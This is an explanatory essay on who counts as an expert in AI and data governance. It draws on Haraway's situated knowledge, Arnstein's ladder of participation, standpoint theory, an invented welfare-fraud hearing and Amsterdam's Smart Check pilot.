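# Situated knowledge and participatory parity in AI and data governance: who counts as an expert

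## What is disputed when people ask who counts as an expert

Governments and companies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) usually take advice first, mostly from engineers, statisticians, lawyers and academic researchers. They seldom get advice from benefit claimants, tenants, patients and others affected by the systems. Since about 2020, a growing number of researchers and campaigners have argued that they should, and some argue that these people are experts in their own right. These arguments draw on historian of science Donna Haraway's view that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and on political philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard that social arrangements must let all adults interact as peers. Sceptics answer that people don't learn how a system works by suffering from its errors, and that elected bodies already represent the people affected.

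### The basic terms

*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) defines AI broadly, including everything from large language models to simple rule-based systems. This breadth is useful because a crude points score can delay the money someone needs for rent just as a sophisticated model can. AI governance means deciding who may build and use such systems, for what purposes and on what terms. Data governance means deciding who may collect, combine, see and keep the data about people that these systems use.

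In ordinary speech, an expert can do or judge something that most people cannot, and other people recognise that ability, usually through a degree, a job title or a list of publications. Most of the dispute is about people who have one without the other. Official documents tend to define experts by recognition. Appendix A of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that is now under revision, describes who does what in an AI project. It describes domain experts as "practitioners or scholars" and lists members of impacted communities separately, among the people who contribute to design. It assigns governance and oversight to people with management, fiduciary and legal authority.

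The same appendix defines the affected community as everyone whom an AI system, or a decision based on its output, affects directly or indirectly, including people who never use it. In a fraud check, the user is the caseworker who reads the score, and the claimant may never learn that a score exists. The affected community is also narrower than the general public. In *Participatory AI?*, Meg Young (2025) points out that some participatory projects consult users and others consult a random sample of citizens, which may dilute the concerns of the people a system is most likely to harm.

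Participation is the most loosely used of these words. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, use it to include the unnoticed work of web users whose clicks supply training data. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) defines it much more strictly, as documented influence that someone can link to a change in the system or the rules around it. Under that definition, a public meeting that changes nothing doesn't count as participation, although it does in the everyday sense.

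### The benefits hearing

The benefits hearing is an invented case. A vendor offers a city a system that reads claims for living-cost benefits and scores each one for likely fraud. Claims that score above a threshold go to an investigator and are not paid until the investigator has finished. After a six-month trial, the city council holds an evening hearing on whether to buy the system. The agenda lists the vendor's engineer and an academic statistician under "expert evidence", and a claimant whom the system wrongly flagged and an organiser from a claimants' group under "public comment".

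The engineer knows how the system calculates a score, which fields on the form it reads, and that it learned from the outcomes of past investigations. She reports that it catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones.

The statistician can use those figures to work out how many of the people flagged are honest. If 3 claims in 100 are fraudulent, then 10,000 claims include 300 fraudulent ones, and the system catches 240 of them. It also flags 970 of the 9,700 honest claims, so about four in five of the 1,210 people flagged have done nothing wrong. He adds that a system trained on past investigations will learn whom the investigators used to suspect.

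The claimant says that the flag held up her money for seven weeks. An investigator eventually told her that having three addresses in one year had triggered it. She had lost her flat and stayed with her sister, then with a friend. Neither the engineer nor the statistician had realised that the address field picks out people who have just lost a home, because the data include people's addresses but don't record why they moved.

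The organiser has met with about sixty flagged claimants. He says many of the honest ones withdraw the claim and borrow money instead of appealing, and the city records the withdrawal as a fraud prevented. If he is right, both of the engineer's percentages are unreliable, because the data includes honest people who gave up and were recorded as fraudsters.

Each speaker knows something the others don't, and each has a blind spot. The claimant cannot tell from her own case how common such cases are. The organiser's sixty people came to him for help, so they are not a random sample, and someone would have to trace a batch of withdrawn claims to test what he says. But a council that counts only the "expert evidence" as evidence would have no reason to order that test.

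Part of the decision also lies outside anyone's special knowledge. The statistician can supply the numbers, but his training can't settle whether catching 240 frauds is worth delaying payments to 970 honest people. Claimants might disagree about it too. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had Montréal residents rate pictures of streets, and they agreed more about some plainly visible qualities than about how inclusive a street was. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but real disagreement remained. Mushkani thinks a city should record that disagreement and deal with it openly instead of treating it as noise in the data.

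### The knowledge reason and the justice reason

The council has two different reasons to hear the claimant and the organiser. The knowledge reason is that the decision will be better informed. The justice reason is that people are owed a say in what a public body does to them, whatever they happen to know. Researchers make the same distinction under other names. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call the motives for participation instrumentalist and normative. They warn that the "better" outcomes of the instrumentalist motive can mean a closer fit with people's needs or simply more profit and legitimacy for the designers. Wielinga and Buijsman contrast outcome-based arguments with relational ones, which concern how people stand towards one another.

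At the benefits hearing, the two reasons usually support listening to the same people, so they are easy to confuse, but either can apply without the other. If three earlier speakers have already explained the address problem and the statistician has measured it, the claimant adds no new fact, and the council does not need to hear her to learn about the problem. But the system stopped her money and will score her next claim, so if people are owed a say in such things, she is owed one as much as the first speaker was. Suppose instead that a retired investigator offers to speak, and that he comes from another city that scrapped a similar system. He may be the best-informed person in the room, and the council would be foolish not to listen, but it owes him no say in the decision.

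The two reasons also call for different arrangements. The council could get the missing facts from a good survey or an audit of withdrawn claims, without any claimant attending a meeting, and it could stop asking once the answers began to repeat. It could also rely on proxy participation, which means consulting professionals or organisations in place of the people affected, but none of these methods gives the claimants themselves a say.

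One dispute is whether the justice reason stands on its own or is an indirect way of getting better decisions. Wielinga and Buijsman give two arguments that it stands on its own, one of which draws on experiments about what people regard as fair. They discuss a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues in which explaining an algorithm to participants did not make them think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change its allocation of goods did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's allocation was already the best. Moreover, the study measured only a feeling of fairness, which a skilful sham could also produce.

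Wielinga and Buijsman's other argument, which does not depend on feelings, draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. She held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. A fraud score that decides who waits seven weeks for money fits this description fairly well. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that if an elected government ordered the system, the claimants had an indirect part in the choice, so the charge of domination no longer holds. But they maintain that the system could still oppress groups whose perspective was not given proper weight.

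Wielinga and Buijsman attribute the opposing view to Holm (2023), that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithmic procedure, at least for the referral decisions Holm discusses. The two views differ most over a system that makes no mistakes. Holm's view would allow the council to adopt it without hearing any claimants, whereas the relational view holds that this would deny claimants something the council owes them. A more practical objection is that participation takes time and money, which the worst-off have least of. Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants, but they accept that some claimants are too unwell to work, and therefore to participate, so the city would have to find another way to represent them.

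### A real case in Amsterdam

Amsterdam had a dispute similar to the benefits hearing. Its Smart Check algorithm scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, including the number of addresses on file, to decide which to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

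The city removed age and other variables that the council had objected to, and continued the pilot. It used what the council knew about the inputs but set aside its judgement on whether the system should exist. The pilot's manager later told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group".

Accounts of the 2023 pilot differ. The journalists report that Smart Check flagged more people than intended, did no better than caseworkers at picking out the right ones, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. According to the project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model apparently performed better, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. In both accounts, the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped Smart Check in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The summary describes the role of citizen participation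 as crucial, but the dates support a smaller claim. The council's advice changed the inputs in 2022, and Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check twenty months later, after the bias results and after an academic adviser had also recommended stopping it.

The city had meanwhile tested its own caseworkers and found that they, too, wrongly flagged some groups more than others. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, told the reporters that the council had always said the existing system discriminated. She did not specify against whom in that remark, so the figures support only the general claim of discrimination.

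### Arnstein's ladder of participation

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the usual tool for judging how much power a body like Amsterdam's council has. It defines citizen participation as citizen power and ranks eight kinds of participation by how far citizens could determine the result. Arnstein was writing about American anti-poverty and urban renewal schemes, above all Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods.

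| Rung | What happens, according to Arnstein | What it would look like at the benefits hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on powerless committees to engineer or display support | The city names the organiser to an advisory group that never discusses the system |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the residents as the problem and set about curing them | The city sends flagged claimants on a course in filling in forms |
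| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, often late and in jargon | The engineer explains the score and takes no questions |
| 4. Consultation | Officials invite opinions and promise nothing | The claimant speaks for five minutes and the council decides as it likes |
| 5. Placation | Residents may advise, and officials keep the right to judge the advice | The organiser joins a standing panel that the council can overrule |
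| 6. Partnership | The two sides negotiate and share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | The council and the claimants' group must agree on the threshold |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto over a particular plan | The claimants' group can block the purchase |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern the programme and manage it | Claimants run the checking of claims themselves |

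Arnstein called rungs 1 and 2 nonparticipation, 3 to 5 tokenism and 6 to 8 citizen power. The most important division is between placation (rung 5) and partnership (rung 6). Up to placation, people may speak but somebody else decides, which is consultation in the broad sense. From partnership upwards they share the decision, and towards the top they control it. Amsterdam's Participation Council was on the placation rung because the city sought its advice and used some of it, but kept the right to ignore the rest.

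The ladder measures power and is little help in judging knowledge. In one of Arnstein's own examples, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents, whom local shopkeepers overcharged, needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. This consultation fully served the knowledge reason for participation without moving anyone up the ladder. Consultation can also mislead. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they wanted small playgrounds above all, but most of them did not know what else was on offer. Arnstein doubted that they would have ranked playgrounds so high had they known that free health insurance was possible.

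Arnstein acknowledged her ladder's limits. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. She also listed arguments against community control, including higher cost, fragmented services, opportunists within the community and a clash with professionalism, which she said were "not to be taken lightly". The objection about professionalism is also a dispute about expertise, because it rests on the assumption that the professionals are the ones who know.

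### How the call for participation reached AI

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers and researchers set out to shape the technologies that employers were introducing. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, stress that UTOPIA, one of its best-known projects, had a legal agreement backed by trade union authority, so the workers' influence did not depend on the employer's goodwill. They also describe parallel work in Latin America. Orlando Fals-Borda developed participatory action research in Colombia, in which people investigate their own conditions in order to change them, and Paulo Freire wrote on education as a route to political understanding. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add an older precedent, the British colonial practice in the 1920s of ruling through local chiefs and presenting this as participation.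 They also describe how large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to make better products at lower cost. Machine learning researchers took up participation late. In July 2020 Kulynych, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, a workshop at one of the field's main conferences, called for systems that the people affected could help to shape. In a paper responding to that call, Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to hide that they are carrying on as before. Three years later Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects had consulted people about particular settings of a system and left the main design decisions to the designers.

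## Haraway's account of situated knowledge

Several of the researchers who want affected people to decide more than a system's settings draw on *Situated Knowledges*, an essay on the philosophy of science by Haraway (1988). She wrote it as a commentary on a book by the philosopher Sandra Harding, and in it she asked what feminists should mean by objectivity. She mentioned artificial intelligence only in passing and did not propose who should sit on a committee. The essay is dense and full of jokes, so a phrase quoted out of context can easily mean something she would have rejected.

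### The dilemma she started from

Haraway describes feminists of the 1980s as torn between two views of science. One was radical social constructionism, which explains scientific facts as the results of persuasion. On this view, the line between scientific insiders and outsiders marks who has power rather than who is closer to the truth. Feminists had good reason to like constructionism, because it helped critics show that biologists' repeated claims about what sex determines had a history and were open to challenge.

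But the constructionist argument applied to every claim, including feminist ones. If "biologists are biased against women" is also just a move in a contest for power, nobody has a reason to believe it. Haraway adds, half joking, that constructionism gave feminists an excuse not to learn modern physics and to stop repairing their own cars, because these were "just texts anyway" and the boys could keep them.

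The other view was feminist empiricism. Feminist empiricists kept a place for objectivity and held that feminists could give a better account of the world than the one they criticised. Haraway agreed that feminists needed a better account, but she worried about any idea of objectivity as rising above human limits, because it hides the choices for which people could hold someone responsible.

Haraway wanted to keep one claim from each side: that all knowledge has a particular history, and that there is still a real world that people can describe more or less faithfully. She called the combination "both contradictory and necessary". For example, which cases a city records as suspected fraud depends on what its investigators chose to look for, but there is still a fact about whether a particular claimant lied on the form.

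### The god trick and its mirror image

To hold the two together, Haraway uses eyesight as her model of knowledge. Every eye and every camera selects, though people often talk as if seeing showed them the world directly. A dog has few cells for colour and a large part of its brain for smell, and an insect's eye and a spy satellite select differently again. Haraway uses the term "god trick" for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. One of her examples is a National Geographic Society centenary book with full-colour pictures of the outer planets. Technicians had assembled these from a space probe's digital signals and enhanced the colours. The pictures weren't fakes. The god trick was to present them as simply what is there, so that readers would not think to ask about the choices behind them.

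*I had nobody to turn to* (DeGuia et al., 2026) examines why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for advice about health and relationships. Several respondents regarded chatbots as free of any human bias. DeGuia et al. call this a "god trick", Haraway's term, because a chatbot's apparent impartiality conceals the human labour and institutional biases behind its answers. The respondents' belief is evidence of how chatbots come across. For evidence that the answers are biased, DeGuia et al. rely on earlier research.

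Haraway's best-known sentence is "only partial perspective promises objective vision". She considers people objective when they can answer for where their claims come from, not when they have no position. She calls claims that nobody can locate "irresponsible", in the literal sense that nobody can call them to account.

The engineer at the benefits hearing says that the system catches 80% of fraudulent claims. She could have said that it flagged 80% of the claims that this city's investigators recorded as fraudulent. The second version is clumsier and claims less, but it gives listeners something specific to ask about, such as how the investigators recorded people who gave up. Stating where a claim comes from makes it easier to check, though it could still be false.

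For Haraway, the fact that everyone sees from somewhere does not make every view equally good. She rejects relativism as firmly as she rejects the god trick, and calls it the god trick's "perfect mirror twin". A relativist declares all positions equal and takes responsibility for none of them. Someone who calls every opinion about the fraud system equally valid, for example, avoids finding out whether any of them is correct. He also repeats the god trick by claiming a view over all the opinions at once.

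A fairly obvious objection is that "all knowledge comes from a position" looks like a claim about all knowledge made from no position. Haraway doesn't address this directly, though she says early on that she is speaking for herself, and nothing in her account forbids general claims if somebody takes responsibility for them. The statistician's arithmetic is a harder case, because anyone who correctly works out from the engineer's figures how many flagged people are honest gets the same answer. Haraway says her point covers the exact sciences too, but it seems to apply much better to choosing what to count, and with which categories, than to the counting.

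### Seeing from below

Haraway thinks that people with little power often see better, but her reasons are more modest than her reputation suggests. She argues that people whom an official account leaves out have a "decent chance" of noticing when somebody claims to see everything, and are less likely to deny that accounts depend on interpretation. She accompanies these claims with warnings.

Haraway sees a "serious danger" in romanticising the less powerful, or in borrowing their view while claiming to see from their position. A well-paid researcher who announces what a community thinks may be performing the god trick. She writes that the standpoints of the subjugated are "not 'innocent' positions" and are as open to criticism and reinterpretation as anyone else's.

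Haraway argues that seeing from below also takes skill, at least as much as the most advanced scientific imaging. Living under a benefits system doesn't by itself enable a person to explain it, just as having a body doesn't enable a person to read a scan of it. She says that people need instruments for this kind of seeing, as for any other. For claimants, these might include old letters, other people's cases, and words for what keeps happening to them.

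Haraway's most relevant warning for committees is that "identity, including self-identity, does not produce science". She argues that science comes from critical positioning, which means working out what one can and cannot see from one's position. She applies this even to testimony about oneself, since people do not fully understand their own situation just by being in it. Each person also occupies more than one position, because gender, race, nation and class intersect, and no one is in all the disadvantaged positions at once or wholly in any of them. Standpoint theory holds that a group can work out a critical understanding from its shared position. Haraway keeps its aim of accountable positioning but denies that there is one feminist standpoint.

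For Haraway, situated knowledge is "about communities, not about isolated individuals". One person's partial view becomes more useful when others can connect it with theirs, which requires translation between groups with different vocabularies and unequal power. Translation always loses something, but Haraway reserves the word "reductionism" for cases where one group's language becomes the compulsory standard for everybody, as when a claimant's account of losing her home has to be recorded as a count of addresses. She objects equally to adding viewpoints together and calling the total the whole picture.

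*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, sums up Haraway's alternative as two differently placed knowers seeing together what neither could see alone. This is a fair summary of the hopeful part of her essay, but it leaves out the work of translation and the possibility that one knower has power over the other, for example by approving their benefit payments.

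### From the essay to technology policy

Writers on AI and data use Haraway to support a practical conclusion. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. All expertise comes from a position, including expertise in engineering and statistics.
2. When experts leave their position unstated, other people cannot hold them to account for what it leads them to choose or overlook.
3. People in other positions can reveal things that these experts miss.
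4. So those who make technology policy should draw on the knowledge of people in other positions, above all the people a system acts on.

Haraway argues directly for the first two steps. She supports the third in the weak form given here, that other people *can* reveal something. She doesn't say they will, and she says nobody can know in advance which viewpoints will matter.

Her best support for the third step comes late in the essay, where she discusses the things and people that researchers study. Researchers tend to treat both as passive material, but people act for reasons of their own, and social scientists who forget this fall into "gross error". The organiser at the hearing describes such an error, in which the city counts an honest person who gives up as a fraud prevented.

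Later writers add the fourth step, which needs more support than the first three. "Other positions" includes many people outside the affected community, such as the retired investigator from another city and the engineers of a rival vendor. To favour claimants over them on grounds of knowledge, these writers must show that claimants are more likely to notice what matters, and Haraway offers only her "decent chance". Using the word "should" also assumes that hearing claimants is worth the time and money, and that an audit would not supply the same facts more cheaply.

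Haraway gives no rule for choosing committee members or for weighing their evidence against a statistician's, and her warnings make a simple rule look unlikely. Reserving a seat for a claimant can't guarantee knowledge if identity doesn't produce it. If nobody knows in advance which viewpoint will be revealing, a fixed list of stakeholder groups will sometimes leave out the one needed. This is perhaps an argument for letting people put themselves forward.

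Haraway's essay also supports participation only on the grounds that it improves knowledge. She believes that ethics and politics underlie disputes about what counts as knowledge, but she doesn't argue that people are owed a say in decisions that affect them.

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, takes the fourth step for data science. He argues that data scientists who say their job is to stay neutral still take a side when they accept a definition of the problem. Software that predicts crime for the police uses the police's idea of crime. According to Green, wage theft, in which employers withhold pay that they legally owe, takes more money than all other theft combined. The police seldom pursue it, so it hardly enters the discussion. A position can shape knowledge in this way without making it false. Green imagines a desert society that knows a great deal about evaporation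 and little about ice, though its scientists may be right about everything they have studied.

He then proposes a participatory data science, in which data scientists design systems with affected communities, who also help decide whether to build them at all. He also wants public bodies that can hold data scientists to account, such as people's councils or city boards with control over municipal algorithms. His article kept the core of this proposal when it appeared in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal special issue that he edited. In both versions he quotes Haraway's call for a kind of objectivity that welcomes contestation, but stops just before her next sentence, which begins "But not just any partial perspective will do".

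The omission matters less than it might, because much of Green's case rests on an argument from justice. He objects that data scientists who pick good causes by themselves are still shaping society without public deliberation, which he calls undemocratic. He also invokes "Nothing about us without us", a slogan of the disability rights movement. Haraway offers no substitute for readers who don't accept this argument.

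Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design*, stay closer to the second step. In their 2021 workshops, participants designed imaginary machine-learning systems while examining their personal and professional standpoints and asking which communities they felt accountable to. The exercise probably makes designers more careful. But a designer can sincerely describe her position without changing how she works. Accountability in Haraway's sense also requires someone else who can question her and get an answer.

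### Widder's interviews with people who build AI

Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, examined what happens when people in the industry speak from their own position. Between early 2021 and late 2023 he interviewed 75 people, mostly in North America and Europe. Most worked in companies, and others were open-source developers, academics or activists. Fifty-seven were men, 13 were women, four were non-binary and one did not say. He varied the questions from person to person and looked for themes in the transcripts. In keeping with the theory, he states his own position as a man trained in computer science who has campaigned against surveillance technology.

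Many of his participants regarded ethics as a chore to finish before releasing a product. Part of the chore was filling in a model card, a short standard document about what a model is for and how well it works. One engineer disliked the cards because they were "subjective", meaning that a colleague with the same model and the same data might answer differently. His team was building tools to fill them in automatically, and he wasn't sure the job needed a person. On Haraway's view, he was wrong to treat this variation as a flaw, because a disagreement between two informed people about a model's risks is worth knowing about, and his tools would remove it from the card.

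Widder's most detailed case is about a woman working on virtual reality, the only woman of colour on her team. The system showed her white hands in place of her own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the system with one hand. She first cited papers on the benefits of diversity, and when that failed she described her own experience. The team told her that nobody had asked for such features, and made the hands grey.

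Widder presents this as a complaint that failed because it came from a particular person's experience. That may be part of the reason, and she worried that colleagues would attribute her view to her identity. But the published papers had also failed, and the team's stated reason was about customers. The case shows at least as clearly that a company can ignore both kinds of evidence when no paying user backs them. Because Widder selected participants for their variety and found others through referrals, his interviews show that such things happen, but not how often.

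He would keep measurement but asks for "humble technical practices", in which researchers say what their numbers cannot capture and direct readers to other sources of knowledge. This is in Haraway's spirit. He goes beyond her when he calls the sharing of lived experience "the preeminent and most true form" of AI ethics, because she would want to examine that experience too.

### LaRosa's orchard

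LaRosa (2026), in *Curated information frameworks and the Governance of artificial intelligence*, applies Haraway to farming. She focuses on local knowledge, the expertise that people build up through long practice in one place and that may not hold elsewhere. Farmers may notice early that insects are becoming resistant to a pesticide, but researchers who treat them only as customers for new methods will not hear about it. LaRosa also argues, more strongly, that engineers can't even say what good performance would be without knowing the local conditions, because a machine that works well in one orchard may work badly or dangerously in the next.

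Her case is an apple-picking robot under development at Oregon State University. In interviews, she asked what it would mean for the robot to be reliable. An engineer talked about performing within tolerances. A grower wanted to know the return on investment. Farmworkers kept asking, "Will it hurt me?" All three could have agreed that the robot must be reliable, but each would have meant something different. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* calls such a word a "counterfeit boundary object", a term that two groups share while each wrongly believes that the other understands it in the same way.

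LaRosa then held a workshop where 36 participants discussed, in small groups, an imagined failure in which the robot leaves more than half the ripe apples on a tree and moves on without explanation, so a human picker has to follow behind. The participants drew up a document setting out what each group needs to know, when, and from whom, without trying to agree on one definition of each disputed word. Farmworkers, for instance, were to get safety explanations tied to what they could see the robot doing. Few projects have come closer to putting Haraway's idea of translation into practice.

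The evidence that the process worked is thin. LaRosa says that participants felt more confident about interpreting the robot's behaviour, but she gives no survey figures, and she sorted the interview answers into group views herself. Her interviewees included farm labour representatives, so some of what she reports as the farmworkers' view may have come from people speaking for them. A larger limit, which she acknowledges, is that the process can give people more authority over what information means but does not by itself shift authority within institutions. For example, a farmworker could finish it very well informed and still have no say in whether the grower buys the robot.

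### The four speakers at the benefits hearing

The four speakers' blind spots at the benefits hearing follow largely from their positions, as Haraway's account would lead one to expect.

| Speaker | Position | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Works for a company that wants to sell the system, and knows claimants through form fields and recorded outcomes | Why people's details change, and whether the recorded outcomes are correct |
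| Statistician | Studies totals from a university, with no claim of his own at stake | Whatever the city never recorded |
| Claimant | Was honest, was flagged, and held on for seven weeks until the money came | How common her case is, what else affects the score, and how dishonest claimants behave |
| Organiser | Represents a claimants' group and hears from people who want its help | Flagged people who never contact him, and anyone who would hide a fraud from him |

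The claimant's evidence is a good test of the warnings about seeing from below. Being flagged was not enough to show her that the system picks out people who have just lost a home. The investigator told her what had triggered the flag, and she supplied the reason behind that trigger. Their finding still needs checking, because the investigator may have simplified or guessed.

The organiser has gone further by comparing some sixty cases, which is nearer to what Haraway means by the knowledge of a community. He has also had to summarise them in a sentence or two for the council, and he leads a group that exists to press claimants' complaints. Because of his position, the council has reason to ask how he chose his examples, and because of the engineer's position, it has just as good a reason to ask about hers.

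The city's agenda makes that second question harder to ask. It lists the engineer and the statistician under "expert evidence", which makes them appear to have no position, and the other two under "public comment", which makes them appear to have little besides a position. The council could also make the opposite mistake by thanking all four for their perspectives, treating those perspectives as equally valid, and voting as it had always meant to. Nobody would then have to find out what happened to the people who withdrew their claims.

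Haraway's account gives the council a reason to investigate, because the engineer and the organiser have said things about the same people that cannot both be true. Tracing the withdrawn claims would produce evidence for or against the organiser, whatever his position. But if the council has to vote that evening, it must decide how far to trust him without that evidence, and Haraway offers no advice on how to do so.

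## Whether being affected gives people better knowledge

If the council has to vote before anyone has traced the withdrawn claims, a councillor might still believe the organiser, reasoning that people affected by a system usually understand it better than the people who run it. Standpoint theory is the best-known defence of a similar idea, though its main proponents claim much less than this councillor does.

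In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) traces standpoint theory to Hegel, who argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx and his followers made a similar argument about industrial workers and capitalism, and in the 1970s several feminists adapted it to women. The best-known early statement of the feminist version is Hartsock's *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), which starts from the work that societies assign to women, such as raising children and providing for daily needs. Hartsock thought this work could begin to build a feminist standpoint but not complete it.

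Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, reports that defenders of standpoint theory disagree about nearly everything except two points. They deny that women, or any other group, share a fixed nature that determines what they know, and that anyone automatically knows better because of their position in society. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held either view.

### Three separate claims

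Haraway starts from the claim that knowledge is situated, meaning that people's position shapes what they can know. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, gives the examples of bus passengers and night-shift workers, who learn things about a city that drivers and day workers don't.

The claim of epistemic advantage is that people in marginal positions are better placed than others to know the answers to some questions. This doesn't follow from the claim that knowledge is situated, because people's positions could shape what they know without any position being better than another.

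The achievement claim is that a group has to work out a standpoint by thinking together about its position and usually by resisting the people who keep it there. Having a position, as everyone does, is therefore not enough to have a standpoint.

Milanovich illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Briana Toole. Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, has to wait for the lift and then for somebody to open a door that has no automatic button. When the college surveys students about access, she lists specific repairs, while her classmate Janie says things seem fine. Elsabeth has an advantage on this question, but Milanovich would not yet say she has a standpoint. She might develop one by working out with others why the college treats the doors as normal and who else has the same problem.

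People can have an advantage without having achieved a standpoint. Wylie found an example in her own field, archaeology, where research on women in past societies grew quickly once women made up more than 20% of a new generation of archaeologists. Nearly half the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism, yet the research challenged sexist assumptions across the discipline. In Wylie's view, a standpoint adds the ability to see how power affects one's own understanding as well as other people's.

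### The argument for an advantage

The case for epistemic advantage has roughly four steps.

1. People with little power do different work and get different treatment, so they come across evidence that others miss.
2. They have to anticipate what powerful people will do, so they get practice at interpreting them.
3. They have less to lose than powerful people if the official account turns out to be wrong.
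4. So on some questions about how power affects them, they are more likely than others to see what is going on.

The classic evidence for the first step comes from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. Her *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986) describes Black women who worked as servants in white American homes, as almost 60% of employed Black women did in 1940. They saw their employers' private lives up close and knew that they would never belong to the family. Collins also recounts how Judith Rollins, a researcher who worked as a domestic for six months, was eating lunch in the kitchen when her employers began talking as if she weren't there. Rollins took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing.

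One objection to standpoint theory is that groups are not uniform. Milanovich lists the political theorist Susan Hekman among the critics who think the theory ties knowledge too tightly to group membership. Collins had already written that Black women experience and express what they share in different ways, depending on their class, region, age and sexual orientation. Harding goes further, saying that there is no typical woman's life and that the women's lives from which feminists have started their thinking are in some respects opposed to one another.

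These replies answer the charge, but they also make membership of a group weaker evidence of what a person knows. A claimant who has lived in the same flat for twenty years has probably never thought about the address field. The council can say that claimants are more likely than councillors to know about such problems, but it can't assume that any particular claimant does.

*Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, makes a different objection. It accepts that Black women had important things to tell the sociologists of the 1980s, but only because sociology had left them out. It argues that their knowledge loses this special value once researchers include a wide range of experiences. This seems right about any particular fact. If the city starts recording why people move, the claimant no longer knows something the city doesn't.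 But the vendor will presumably update the system, and flagged claimants will be the first to encounter the new errors, so they may regain their advantage with each update for as long as nobody else is in a position to notice.

Wylie supports the second step with a novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a Black domestic worker solves a murder in the white family that employs her. Blanche's living depends on reading her employers' moods and motives. When she is unsure of a guess, she checks it with an older woman who hears what other servants have noticed. The novel describes well how an advantage might work, but it is weak evidence that one exists, because Neely invented both the murder and Blanche's success in solving it. Hester (2024), in *Sight Beyond Site*, adds a plausible real-world mechanism. People of colour who grow up with films and books made for white audiences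 get constant practice at imagining lives unlike their own, while white audiences get much less.

But Wylie also quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, who held that oppressed people know the everyday workings of their oppression best, but may not know how it began or what keeps it going, partly because it has denied them education. Wylie's example is factory workers near the Mexican border, who know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them but may have no way of finding out why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Similarly, flagged claimants know what a seven-week delay does to a household, but not whether the city chose its threshold to suit the number of investigators it could afford.

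Hester thinks the problem is more basic than missing information. A social system consists of relations between many people and institutions, and nobody encounters all of them in daily life, so experience reveals the system's effects much better than its mechanisms. She quotes the philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò's remark that "Oppression is not a prep school." She also points to consciousness-raising, in which women met to compare their experiences and look for patterns in them. They would not have needed to do this if experience alone explained the system.

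Harding replies with a weaker claim, that marginal lives supply research with its problems, "not the solutions", and that the solutions may lie in what policymakers believe and do. Anyone can start from those problems, as Hegel did without being a slave. She thinks researchers need such a starting point because having different scientists check an experiment by repeating it doesn't reveal values they all share, however carefully they work. It tends to reveal the values on which they differ, because these lead to different results. Her example, from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, is that men who never fed, cleaned or nursed people took this work for part of nature, so they did not ask why societies assign it to women.

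This is a strong defence of asking affected people what to investigate. It is no defence of taking their word for the answer.

The third step concerns motives. Blanche has no stake in whether her employers think well of themselves. Harding argued in a 1997 reply to Hekman, which Hester quotes, that dominant groups have more interest than others in not asking how social relations really work. The city records each withdrawal as a prevented fraud, which is at least convenient for it.

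Affected people have interests too. The claimant will be better off if the council rejects the system, whether or not she is right about it. People also absorb the official account of themselves, so a flagged claimant may well conclude that she filled in the form badly. Wylie, who doesn't claim that marginalised people are neutral, argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for objective results. She thinks people should judge a claim by how well it fits the evidence, agrees with other knowledge and explains what happened. The same standard applies to both sides, so the city's motives are a reason to check its figures but not a reason to believe the organiser's.

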